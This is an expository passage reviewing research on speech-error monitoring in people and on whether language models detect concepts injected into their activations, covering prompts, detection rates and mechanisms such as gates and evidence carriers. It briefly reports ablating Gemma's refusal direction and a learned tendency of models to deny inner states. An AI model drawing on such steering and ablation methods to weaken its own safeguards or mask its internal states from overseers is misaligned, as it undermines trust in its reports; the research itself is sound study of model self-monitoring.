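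Different abilities predicted how often people detected their sound errors and their meaning errors. Among 58 people with enough sound errors to analyse, those who spoke in longer utterances and did better on two measures of mental control detected more of them. Among 32 people with enough meaning errors, the only predictor was a test in which participants heard a word and chose the matching picture from several related ones. How well people understood sentences made little difference.

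The result for meaning errors fits the perceptual loop, since the test measures word comprehension, but it may also reflect a problem with producing words. A person who can't tell a cat from a dog in a set of animal pictures may have lost some of the features that distinguish them, and speakers need those features to choose words as well as to understand them. Overall naming accuracy was almost unrelated to the detection of either kind of error, with correlations of 0.08 for meaning errors and −0.06 for sound errors. This counts somewhat against the conflict account, although that account makes predictions about the strength of particular links rather than overall accuracy.

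Poor detection of sound errors was associated with damage to white matter in the left frontal lobe and to the nearby prefrontal cortex, which supports mental control. Mandal and colleagues found no area linked to poor detection of meaning errors, but they had brain scans from only 29 people for that analysis. The two kinds of detection were moderately correlated (0.57), so they probably share some mechanisms.

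### Words from the other language

Bilinguals sometimes say a word from the wrong language, such as a Dutch word in an English sentence. Declerck, Lemhofer and Grainger, in *Bilingual language interference initiates error detection*, used these errors to test the two theories against each other. Participants switched between languages as they produced sentences. Switching increases interference between the languages, which should help speakers detect the errors if the conflict account is right. It also makes speech harder to understand, so speakers should detect fewer of them if the perceptual account is right. Speakers corrected a higher share of the errors just after switching languages than when they continued in the same one, as the conflict account predicts.

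The haunted-hotel experiment had a similar outcome. Burgess and Nozari's simple model failed to reproduce it, so conflict alone may not explain either result. Bilinguals who have just switched languages may also be particularly alert to which language they are speaking, and that could help a perceptual monitor too.

Intrusions from another language are unusual because the wrong word is often a translation of the right one. A monitor that compared only meanings would miss these errors. Levelt's monitor can detect them only because it also checks whether the words suit the language and the situation.

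### Opposite predictions for related errors

A monitor that compares only part of each word's meaning should miss "dog" said for "cat" more often than "table" said for "cat". In the small network from the earlier example, "dog" shares three of the ten features of "cat". A monitor that checked all ten features would reject both wrong words. A monitor that checked only two, chosen at random, would accept "dog" about 7% of the time and never accept "table".

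Roelofs's version has no such partial matches, so "dog" fails its check as completely as "table". To predict that speakers miss related errors, his theory must also assume that errors similar to the target are less likely to be detected. *Halting in Single Word Production* notes that monitor-based explanations of speech errors usually make this assumption.

The conflict account's prediction depends on why the wrong word won, as the small network can show with two cases. In the first, random noise at the last step pushes the wrong word ahead. In the second, there is no noise, but the wrong word's features get outside activation of 150, compared with 100 for those of "cat".

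| Why the wrong word won | "Dog" leads "cat" by | Conflict | "Table" leads "cat" by | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (average lead) | 0.011 | 4.5 | 0.007 | 4.9 |
| Outside activation | 0.028 | 3.6 | 0.042 | 3.2 |

When noise causes the error, "dog" and "table" each beat "cat" only narrowly, and conflict is high. If anything, "table" is slightly easier to detect, because it starts further behind and barely gets past "cat" when it wins. When outside activation causes the error, "dog" is easier to detect, because the features it shares with "cat" keep "cat" closer behind. A monitor with a threshold of 3.4 would detect "dog" and miss "table", and it would not flag "cat" when it wins without interference, since the conflict is then 2.9.

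A conflict monitor is less able to detect a wrong word when the outside activation is stronger. If that activation doubles to 300, conflict falls to 2.2 for "dog" and 1.7 for "table", both lower than when the network correctly chooses "cat". The monitor would then rate the wrong word as less likely to be an error than the correct one, though a monitor that compares meanings could still reject the wrong word.

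## Whether speakers miss related substitutions more often

A direct test would compare how often people notice saying "dog" for "cat" with how often they notice saying "table" for "cat". This is hard because healthy speakers almost never say "table" in the laboratory, where the researcher knows the target. They do make unrelated errors in conversation, but nobody can count the ones that both speaker and listener missed. Much of the evidence is therefore indirect, and the oldest argument starts from errors like "rat" for "cat".

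### The argument from mixed errors

A mixed error resembles the target in both meaning and sound. Dell and Reich (1981), in *Stages in sentence production*, found that such errors are common among recorded word substitutions. If speakers chose a word and retrieved its sounds in two separate steps, a mixed error would occur only when a meaning error happened to sound like the target or a sound error happened to be related to it in meaning. Slips contain more mixed errors than such coincidences would produce, which psychologists call the mixed-error effect.

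One explanation is that an editor checks words before speech and more often misses a wrong word that resembles the right one. If the speaker means "cat", the editor would stop "dog" fairly often but would be more likely to miss "rat", which also sounds like "cat". Dell and Reich proposed instead that information leaks between the two steps, as in Dell's later network, where the sounds of "cat" help to activate "rat". *Speech errors* also describes an improbably high share of slips that seem to involve faults at two stages at once, and suggests that the stages run in parallel, with checking. Leakage and editing could therefore both contribute.

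A collection of slips can't show which explanation is right, because it contains only the errors that speakers said aloud. Suppose speakers plan 100 errors like "dog" and 10 like "rat", and an editor stops 60% of the first kind but only 30% of the second. They would say 40 errors like "dog" and 7 like "rat", so the share of mixed errors would rise from 9% to 15%. The collection would have the same share if feedback had made 15% of the planned errors mixed and an editor had stopped both kinds equally often. Listeners also miss some errors, which could add to the surplus or hide it.

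Even if an editor causes the effect, it may catch related words as often as unrelated ones. The example compares "rat" with "dog", and both are related in meaning to "cat". An editor that was worse only at catching words that sound similar would produce the same surplus, while still catching "dog" as often as "table". Finding out whether speakers miss related substitutions more often requires experiments that vary meaning and sound separately.

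### Stopping in the middle of a picture's name

*Halting in Single Word Production* (Slevc and Ferreira, 2006) tested this without waiting for speakers to make errors. Students named line drawings as fast as they could. On three quarters of the trials, they either saw the picture alone or were also given its correct name. On the rest, a different word appeared about three tenths of a second after the picture, and the students had to stop themselves from naming the picture. This word was meant to stand in for the inner speech that the comprehension system would normally check. The researchers counted a student as having stopped if they said no more than two sounds of the name.

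For a picture of a lamp, the word could be "lantern" (similar in meaning and sound), "candle" (similar only in meaning), "landing" (similar only in sound) or "package" (similar in neither). Later experiments used printed words, or words that rhymed with the picture's name. Each analysis included 48 students.

| Wrong word | Stopped when the sound was similar | Stopped when the sound was different | Stopped when the meaning was similar | Stopped when the meaning was different |
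|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heard, same beginning | 20.8% | 38.7% | 29.3% | 30.2% |
| Printed, same beginning | 32.2% | 37.2% | 34.5% | 34.8% |
| Heard, rhyming | 34.8% | 38.1% | 37.6% | 40.0% |
| Printed, rhyming | 36.3% | 42.5% | 41.3% | 41.0% |

Similar sound made stopping harder in every experiment, although with spoken rhymes the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Similar meaning made no reliable difference in any experiment. In the first, "lantern" was about as hard to stop for as "landing", so meaning didn't add to the effect of sound.

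Timing explains part of the large effect in the first row. Someone listening for a word other than "lamp" can reject "candle" at its first sound but has to wait for the third sound of "landing". A printed word arrives all at once, and with printed words the difference fell from 18 percentage points to 5. Similarity at the end of a word seems to matter too. Slevc and Ferreira examined 274 recorded substitutions that sounded like their targets, and found that the first sound matched in 61% and the last in 65%. (They had selected errors that sounded similar, so only the comparison between the two ends is informative.)

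These results were unexpected under the perceptual loop theory. If speakers compare meanings and miss near matches, they should have found it harder to stop for "candle" than for "package". Slevc and Ferreira concluded that speakers compare the sounds of words rather than their meanings.

The stopping rates can also be used to estimate how many extra mixed errors such an editor could produce. With the rates in the first row, it would let through 79% of similar-sounding errors and 61% of the others, making similar-sounding errors about 1.3 times as common as they would otherwise be. With the rates for printed words that began alike, the factor is less than 1.1. But the students worked under unusual time pressure, and an editor may catch far more errors in everyday speech. If it stopped 80% of similar-sounding errors and 90% of the others, it would make similar-sounding errors twice as common.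 So an editor could account for the mixed-error effect without missing "dog" more often than "table".

Related words don't seem to have slowed the naming itself, which would have given students more time to stop and hidden a weakness in the monitor. In the first experiment, students who failed to stop took 540 milliseconds to name the picture when the word was related and 548 when it wasn't. A better objection is that students could do the task by comparing sounds. Any word except the exact name was a signal to stop, so students didn't need to consider what it meant. They did take in some of the meaning, since the emotional content of the words affected stopping in a fifth experiment, but similarity in meaning again had no effect.

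The students had also planned the right word and were checking it against a wrong one from outside, so they hadn't made an error themselves. A monitor that relies on conflict between planned words may behave quite differently when the speaker has chosen the wrong word.

### Children who name the wrong animal

Children make enough real errors to study when they have to name many similar things in quick succession. In *Did I say dog or cat?*, Hanley, Cortis and colleagues asked 65 English schoolchildren, most of them between five and seven, to describe how cartoon animals moved around a screen, with answers such as "The dog moved below the rabbit and the monkey". The same nine animals appeared throughout, and the researchers told the children to correct any mistake they noticed. Because the animals were in view, a listener could tell when a child named the wrong one, which is often impossible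 when a child talks about something that happened at home.

The researchers left out three children who had trouble with "up" and "down". The others said one animal name for another 792 times and corrected 344 of these errors, or 43%. The average of the children's individual correction rates was higher, at 52%, which suggests that the children who made the most errors corrected a smaller share of them.

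Older children corrected more of their errors, and so did children who were better at naming pictures in a separate test, even after the researchers accounted for age. The researchers used the pattern of errors in that test to estimate how strongly each child linked meanings to words and words to sounds. Only the strength of the links between meanings and words predicted how often a child corrected an animal name, which fits the conflict account. Memory for digits made no difference, so children probably didn't leave errors uncorrected just because they had forgotten which animal moved.

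Children therefore leave about half of these related substitutions uncorrected, much as adults do. Levelt's speakers corrected 46% of their wrong colour names, which were all related substitutions too, since one colour replaced another. Neither task gives a correction rate for unrelated errors. The children made only one, saying "above" for "dog", and Hanley and colleagues left it out of the analysis.

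The task could still test a graded version of the claim. "Dog" is closer to "cat" than "elephant" is, so if speakers miss closer substitutions more often, children who mean "cat" should correct "dog" less often than "elephant". The comparison would have to account for how often children confuse each pair. It would also have to account for fragments, because a child who stops after "el-" may have caught an error that a count of complete wrong words would leave out.

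### Hearing one's own voice say something else

In Levelt's theory, speakers get a second chance to catch an error when they hear themselves make it. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring*, tested this stage by replacing what people heard themselves say. Their 78 Swedish participants wore sound-isolating headsets and did a Stroop task, in which they named the colour a word was printed in while ignoring the colour it spelled. The experimenters secretly recorded some of the answers. Later, when a participant said "grön" (green), the headset blocked the sound and played an earlier recording of the same participant saying "grå" (grey), or the other way round. A question on the screen then asked what the participant had said.

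Each participant completed 250 trials with up to four exchanges. When the recording started within 5 to 20 milliseconds of the spoken word, participants detected 32% of the exchanges and were certain about no more than 4%. When the timing was worse, they detected 55.5% and were certain about 24%, so poor timing revealed the exchanges more reliably than the wrong word did.

Participants who hadn't detected an exchange usually believed that they had said the inserted word.

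| Response after an undetected exchange | Share |
|---|---|
| Gave the inserted word when asked what they had said | 38.5% |
| Corrected themselves, as though they had said the wrong colour | 16.5% |
| Gave the word they had really said, but later described the trial as their own mistake | 29.7% |
| Gave the word they had really said, with no sign of what they believed | about 15% |

The first three rows add up to about 85%. By comparison, participants reported their own answer correctly 99.4% of the time after trials without an exchange, so they weren't simply confused by the question.

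The participants in the second and third rows noticed that the word was the wrong colour for the task but not that the headset had supplied it. Some of them had therefore detected an error in the sense that matters for slips. The 32% includes only people who noticed the exchange, so it can't be used to estimate how often speakers hear their own wrong words.

The detection rate may also be lower than the share of alert participants. Once participants had detected an exchange, they could watch for others, so the researchers excluded their later trials. Suppose half of 100 people would detect every exchange and the other half none. The alert people would contribute 50 detected exchanges, one each, and the others 200 undetected ones, four each, which gives a detection rate of 20%.

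Lind and colleagues argue that people partly learn what they have said by listening to themselves. Their findings show that hearing can override the speaker's other evidence, including the feel of the mouth, but not that related words are harder to notice. "Grön" and "grå" are both colours, start with the same two sounds, and were both possible answers in the task. The experiment had no exchange with an unrelated word, or even with a colour that sounded different. The researchers expect people to reject an inserted word that makes no sense in the situation, but that would be a difference between words that fit the task and words that don't. Neither "chair" nor "paint" would fit a colour-naming task, even though "paint" is related to colour.

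### How many animals did Moses take on the ark?

The best evidence that related words are easy to miss comes from people who are reading or listening to someone else. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know that the ark was Noah's. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* describes the original experiments by Erickson and Mattson, who warned participants that some questions might be distorted. Across four such questions, participants still answered as if the question were undistorted 52.3% of the time, despite having the knowledge needed to spot the problem.

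The wrong name has to be fairly close to the right one for people to miss it. They rarely miss the error when the question says Nixon took the animals on the ark, which shows that readers do check the name to some extent. They seem to accept "Moses" because he, like Noah, is a man from the Old Testament with a story about water, while Nixon has too little in common with Noah. The names "Moses" and "Noah" also have two syllables each and the same stressed vowel, so their similar sound may help too.

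Attention also affects how often people miss a substitution. When Erickson and Mattson turned the question into a true-or-false statement that began with the name, as in "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", the rate of wrong answers fell to 26.5%. Either the new form or the name's new position could be responsible, but participants now had more reason to consider whether the name was right. Levelt likewise thought that speakers caught more of their own errors when they paid closer attention.

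A speaker who says "Moses" for "Noah" has information that a reader of the Moses question lacks. The speaker intended to mention Noah and may have activated his name, so the speaker could notice the error by comparing the word with the intended meaning or by detecting a conflict between the two names. The reader had no such intention and, to notice the error, has to bring Noah to mind from a question that mentions someone else. It is also reasonable for a listener to answer the question the other person probably meant, but speakers have no reason to guess what they themselves meant.

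If speakers check their own words with the comprehension system, as the perceptual loop theory proposes, then evidence about comprehension is more relevant to how they catch their own errors. Even so, we can't assume the same detection rates. According to Gauvin and Hartsuiker, people detect more errors in other people's speech than in their own, although the balance between meaning errors and sound errors is similar in both. The Moses illusion shows that readers can miss a related word when their attention is on something else, but not how often speakers miss one when checking what they have just said.

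### Repair rates for related and unrelated errors

A few findings from healthy speakers come closer to the comparison needed, and they don't favour the claim that speakers miss related substitutions more often. In the Simon Fraser database, speakers corrected synonym errors as often as other substitutions, though errors that listeners missed could hide a difference. In the haunted-hotel experiment, speakers corrected a larger share of their errors when the two nouns in the sentence were related. Meringer's collection only allows a comparison between wrong words and sound errors. Its speakers corrected 70–80% of their sound errors, a larger share than of their wrong words, but sound errors often produce non-words, which could make them easier to notice.

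The error-related negativity is a change in the brain's electrical activity that follows a mistake. In *Brain Error–Monitoring Activity is Affected by Semantic Relatedness*, Ganushchak and Schiller played distractor words to people who were monitoring their speech. The signal was largest after errors made with related distractors. If a larger signal means better detection, related competition helps people notice errors, as it can in the conflict account. However, the researchers varied the distractors' relatedness, and an error made after a related distractor needn't be a related substitution. A strong signal also doesn't guarantee that the speaker will correct the error.

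People with aphasia make many more wrong-word errors than other speakers, including unrelated ones, so they could provide the missing comparison between related and unrelated errors. The coding rules in Nozari's *Criteria for error detection and repair in aphasia* would allow this comparison. If the target is "cat", then "dog" is a semantic error, "rat" is mixed and "pencil" is unrelated. A rejection such as "dog... no" counts as detection even if the person never finds the right word.

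The two categories treat repeated answers differently, though. If someone repeats an earlier answer, the coder counts it as a semantic error if it is related to the new picture, but as a perseveration rather than an unrelated error if it isn't. A person stuck on "cat" would therefore add to the semantic errors when the picture shows a monkey but not to the unrelated errors when it shows a lamp. Nozari also warns that some people may reject an answer because the tester hasn't reacted positively. If testers look more puzzled by an unrelated word like "pencil" than by a related one like "dog", unrelated errors could seem easier to detect than they are.

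Published studies of how often people with aphasia notice or correct their errors mostly compare semantic errors with sound errors. Mandal and colleagues found almost equal detection rates for the two, but they set mixed errors aside and gave no separate rate for unrelated words. In a table in *EEG Error Prediction as a Solution*, eight people with aphasia corrected an average of about 11% of their semantic errors and 34% of their sound errors. A patient known as G., whom Gauvin and Hartsuiker describe, showed the opposite pattern, successfully repairing 64% of his semantic errors and only 38% of his sound errors, often after several attempts. A successful repair requires finding the right word as well as noticing the wrong one, so these figures partly reflect which words people could still produce.

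Pooling the errors of many patients could also be misleading. In *Error detection and correction among adults with aphasia in a naming task*, Yeaton, Walker and colleagues analysed 156 people and found that only the strength of their links between meanings and words predicted whether they would try to correct an error. In models like Dell's, weak links between meanings and words also lead to more unrelated words. People who make many unrelated errors may therefore be poor at detecting errors of every kind.

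An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. One person has mild aphasia and detects 60% of all errors, while another has severe aphasia and detects 20%. Each person detects related and unrelated errors at the same rate.

| Speaker | Related errors detected | Unrelated errors detected |
|---|---|---|
| Mild aphasia | 12 of 20 (60%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Severe aphasia | 2 of 10 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
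| Both together | 14 of 30 (47%) | 7 of 25 (28%) |

The combined figures make related errors look much easier to detect than unrelated ones, although neither speaker detects them at a higher rate. A fair analysis would compare the two kinds of error within each speaker.

### How strong the human pattern is

The evidence that speakers miss their own slips more often when the wrong word is related to the intended one is weak. The experiment that varied only meaning found no effect, and in the closest evidence from real errors, speakers corrected related errors as well as unrelated ones or better. This evidence is not decisive, because no study described here gives separate detection rates for related and unrelated wrong words from the same healthy speakers, so a small effect in either direction is still possible. There is better evidence that speakers miss substitutions that sound similar,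 at least when they compare a planned word with one presented to them.

The case is much stronger for words that someone else supplies. People often accept a related name in a question, especially if the question directs their attention elsewhere, and usually reject a remote one. The speech-exchange experiment suggests that people can also accept a supplied word as their own when they hear it in their own voice at the right moment and it is a possible answer, but it is unknown whether its meaning has to be close to the target's.

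An injected concept comes from outside, like the name in the Moses question, but it acts while the model is producing its answer, like the competition behind a slip. The human evidence therefore gives more reason to expect a relatedness effect when a model rereads a finished answer than when it detects a disturbance as it writes. A test of this would need to record whether the model is rereading its answer or detecting a disturbance as it writes, and to include unrelated concepts that take over the answer as completely as the related ones.

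## How a model detects an injected concept before it writes

Speakers stop some errors before saying them, so at least part of their monitoring doesn't depend on hearing the word. To test whether a model can notice an injected concept this early, an experimenter needs the model's report before the concept appears in the text, because a model that has already written "bread" in an answer about something else can infer the injection from its own words.

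### The injected-thought test

Lindsey told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its neural activity and that some trials would be controls. He then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. A trial counted as a success if the model stayed coherent, said yes before writing the concept's name, and identified the concept correctly. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It never claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection, so its false-alarm rate is probably below 3%.

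When the model writes "Yes", the text doesn't yet contain the concept, so the information must come from the model's internal activity. Naming the concept is weaker evidence of detection, because a vector for bread makes "bread" more likely wherever a noun fits.

A model might also say yes because that gives it a way to bring up bread. To rule this out, Lindsey told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and it still detected 18% of injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used a prompt that penalised any mention of a concept. The models still reported a moderate share of injections, with no false alarms.

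Detection depends heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", an injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but the model appeared to notice the concept in just 2 of 50 answers.

Opus 4.1 was best at detecting abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", though it detected some concepts in every category. Random vectors were much harder to detect. The model noticed none until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it noticed 9 in 100. At strength 4, it detected concept vectors with their direction reversed about as often as ordinary ones. A reversed "bread" vector has no obvious meaning, and the words the model offered for reversed vectors, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern. The model can therefore detect a disturbance that doesn't stand for any recognisable concept,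 but some directions are much easier to detect than others.

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, ran the test on six open models that accept pictures as well as text. Each model received a blank grey picture and had to state what it saw, whether it detected an injected thought, and what the thought was. A correct answer named the concept as a thought rather than as something in the picture.

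| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept correctly | Reported a random vector | False alarms without injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 34.7% | 0% | 1 of 151 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 4.7% | 9.3% | 0 of 151 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0% | 6.7% | 21.3% | 28 of 151 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0 of 51 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 150 of 151 |
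| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 1.3% | 0% | 0 of 151 |

Gemma's rate is higher than that of Opus 4.1, but the prompts, strengths and scoring differ too much to rank the two. (The trials without injection nearly all used pictures of objects, and InternVL and LLaVA raised no false alarms on the grey one.)

Under the same injection, Gemma wrote the exact concept word in 31.3% of trials when the prompt asked about injected thoughts, but in only 3.3% when it asked for the first word that came to mind. Asking about injected thoughts therefore seems to make Gemma more likely to name the concept. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because Gemma may already strongly favour one word when asked for any word, and the injected concept would have to overcome that preference.

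### Evidence carriers and gates

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how an injected vector leads Gemma3-27B to answer "Yes". The researchers injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. They then used transcoders, which use a large set of features to approximate the part of each layer that processes one token position at a time.

Without an injection, the model answers "No", and features in layers 45 to 61, which the researchers call gates, push it towards that answer. From layer 38, just after the injection, hundreds of thousands of other features, called evidence carriers, each respond to disturbances in particular directions. Some are specific, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others normally respond to interjections. Each carrier weakens the gates slightly. When enough carriers are active, the gates no longer keep "No" the more likely answer,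 and the model reports an injection.

To test this account, the researchers left the vector in place but reset the 200 strongest gates to the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also copied the weakened gate values into runs without an injection, and the model claimed to detect a thought in up to 25.1% of them. When they switched off the evidence carriers, the activity of the strongest gate roughly doubled. Switching off the 200 features that most directly promote "Yes" made no meaningful difference, so detection seems to work by suppressing the answer "No".

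The strongest gate loses activity when the injection grows in either direction, which also explains why reversed vectors work. The researchers took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between them in both directions. The model detected both injections in 23.3% of the pairs. A vector that simply pointed towards "yes" would not explain this, because its reverse would point towards "no".

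Naming the concept relies on largely separate machinery from detecting it. When the researchers began the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about", it named the concept in 57.7% of trials, and in 46.2% after they reset the gates. A model that answers "No" can therefore still have the information needed to name the concept. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) reports a similar experiment on Mamba-3 and Nemotron, which carry information forward in a recurrent state. With the opening supplied, the injected word was the most likely next token for 49 of 101 concepts in Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 in Nemotron. These figures don't measure detection, because the experimenters supplied the "Yes".

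The ability to tell injections from controls appears late in training. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and at about the same rate in trials with one. Tests on successive versions of another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, showed that training it to imitate example answers didn't help, but training it on pairs of better and worse answers did. Any single subject area in that paired data was enough to produce some detection, and none was necessary, which fits Lindsey's view that the ability developed for some other purpose.

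Training also seems to reduce detection. When the researchers removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The gates remained, so the model's denials have at least two causes, the gates and a learned tendency to avoid claiming inner states.

### Attention heads that report a position

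*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a different task and found a different set of components. The researchers listed ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with the right label or "none", and the researchers scored only its first output token, so the model couldn't detect the injection by reading its own output.

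| Model | Correct position (chance is 10%) | Correct "none" without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

These rates are somewhat inflated because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in earlier trials. LLaMA also named a position in more than a third of the trials without an injection.

In each model, the researchers found 32 "gate heads", attention heads in the middle layers that affect whether the model reports a position at all. One or two "router heads" in a later layer affect which position it reports. In one experiment, the researchers took a run without an injection and replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from an injection at one position, and the router heads' outputs with those from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in about 38–40%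 of trials and the gate heads' position in 3–5%. When the gate heads were reset to their values without an injection, the models answered "none" much more often, even if the router heads still carried a position.

This appears to conflict with *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which found that no single attention head made a meaningful difference. The difference in tasks probably explains the discrepancy. In Lindsey's design, the vector is also present at the last token before the reply, so the features there can respond to it directly. Zou and colleagues injected at a single earlier token, so only attention can bring that information forward. The two studies also use "gate" differently. The gate features in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* promote "No" and are weakened by an injection, while Zou and colleagues' gate heads carry a signal altered by the injection.

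Zou and colleagues also asked why models locate some concepts better than others. Compared with concepts that were harder to locate, easily located ones produced changes only 1.1 to 1.2 times as large in what the gate heads compare against, but these changes lined up 1.2 to 1.8 times as well with the pattern the heads respond to. The direction of the change therefore matters more than its size, as it did with Lindsey's random vectors.

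### Detection without the right name

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model falsely reported an injection in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies, but it correctly named the concept in no more than 13.9% at any layer. For Llama, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%.

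Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those answers (74.8%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. For Qwen, "apple" seems to be a standard example of a word, since it gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word". This doesn't explain Llama's guesses, because Llama gives "apple" a probability of only 0.01% on the same request. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

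Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the detector is content-agnostic, meaning it detects that something is odd but not what. They argue that if the detector gave the model access to the injected concept, the model's wrong guesses should be similar to that concept, such as "cake" when the concept is "bread".

The scoring weakens this argument. The judge model counted any related concept as correct, such as "weather" for "lightning", so near misses couldn't appear among the wrong guesses. The low rate of correct guesses under such a lenient rule is better evidence, and so is the large number of "apple" guesses.

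The priming experiment tests whether detection and naming can change separately. In the usual prompt, the model acknowledges the explanation with "Ok." Lederman and Mahowald replaced "Ok." with the concept word, such as "Bread.", so that the model seemed to have said it for no reason. The stray word caused no false alarms when nothing was injected. When the concept was injected, the word improved naming more than detection at every layer. Qwen's largest gain in naming was from 6.1% to 23.8%, and its largest gain in detection was from 22.7% to 34.1%. Having the word in the prompt should make the model name the concept more often, but if detection depended on recognising the concept, it should have improved about as much.

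In another experiment, stopping the injection at the end of the question, before Qwen began its reply, barely changed detection. But for injections at layer 50 or later, stopping early made the model mention the concept much less often, so correct naming seems to depend partly on the vector still pushing the model towards the word during the reply.

The timing of the guesses supports this. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones appeared after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. The condition for takeover may explain the delay. "Apple" starts with a lead where the reply names a concept, and the injected concept has to overcome that lead. A longer reply gives the vector more tokens at which to do so.

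The detector is more sensitive to some concepts than to others. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, detection ranged from 97% for "trees" to 0% for "monuments", and some evidence carriers respond only to particular topics. These findings are compatible with Lederman and Mahowald's if information about the content is lost between the carriers and the gates. Many topic-specific carriers weaken the same few gates, so a weak gate contains little information about which carriers weakened it.

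### A general push towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to anything. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found this in Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, in *Detecting the Disturbance*. After they corrected for the model's usual preference for "NO", it seemed to detect strong injections at the first layer with 97.3% accuracy. The injection raised the logit of "YES" relative to "NO" by 3.19 when the model was asked about injections, but by 3.22 when it was asked unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two shifts were almost identical across 40 combinations of layer and strength.

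Larger models mostly pass this control, as Opus 4.1 did in Lindsey's experiment and Gemma did when Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested it. Lederman and Mahowald tried 20 such questions on Qwen, and among those it normally answers with no, its answers changed substantially on only one. On that question, it claimed a special interest in fruits in 22.7% of steered trials.

Lederman and Mahowald then used harder controls, with prompts closely modelled on the real test. With a strong injection at layer 30, Qwen said that it could feel hands in 29% of trials and that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so the controls don't explain the whole effect. They do suggest that part of it is a readiness to say yes to this kind of question.

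In a further control, Lederman and Mahowald asked the steered model whether another model, whose conversation it could read, had received an injection. The steered model had no evidence either way, yet at many layers it answered yes as often as it did about itself. At early layers it answered yes less often about the other model, which they first took as a sign that the steered model had direct access to its own state. They became less confident in this interpretation when equally long prompts about the steered model itself lowered the rate just as much.

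Tasks without a yes-or-no answer avoid this problem. When Hahami and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B that one of ten sentences contained an injected thought, it picked the right sentence in up to 88% of trials. It was also up to 83% accurate at judging which of two sentences had the stronger injection. It could do both only when the injection was in the early layers. A general push towards "yes" can't produce these results or those of Zou and colleagues. So even a model that fails the yes-or-no test can use information about where an injection occurred.

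### Altered text and altered activity

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that Lindsey's test can't distinguish a model that responds specifically to interventions from one that responds to anything unusual. Both would get the same score because, in his trials, the model's activity is unusual exactly when he has altered it.

To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed the ordinary test, often classed these trials as injections. That alone doesn't show that they couldn't tell a prompt from an injection, because the only other option, that nothing had happened, was also false. But both models still failed when the researchers added a third option for manipulation through the text. Llama performed near chance and favoured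 the injection option, while Qwen mostly answered that there had been no intervention.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, but falsely told the model that they had retrained its weights to favour a concept. It detected the injection about as well as when they described the method correctly.

Lindsey partly answered this question by injecting a concept while a model read an unrelated sentence, then asking the model either to name the thought or to copy the sentence. All the Claude models he tested did both well above chance, so the injected concept hadn't simply replaced the sentence.

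The separation is less reliable with pictures. At the best injection strength, Gemma reported the injected concept as something it saw in 22.7% of trials, and at twice that strength in 51%. A picture of an unrelated object cut the rate of correct thought reports from 34.7% to 2.7%. With a slightly reworded prompt and no injection, Gemma reported injected thoughts for 93% of the pictures. The reported thoughts were usually associations with the picture, such as "loyalty" for a dog.

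Singh and colleagues also argue that even a perfect score wouldn't demonstrate introspection in the strong sense of a model representing facts about its own states, because a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activity is unusually large could detect injections too. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change counts as introspection if the report depends on the change and isn't a direct translation of it into words. This dispute matters less for a comparison with speech monitoring, because a monitor only has to respond to errors. The conflict monitor that psychologists propose for speakers is hardly more sophisticated than the rule Singh and colleagues describe.

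### Signals that don't reach the answer

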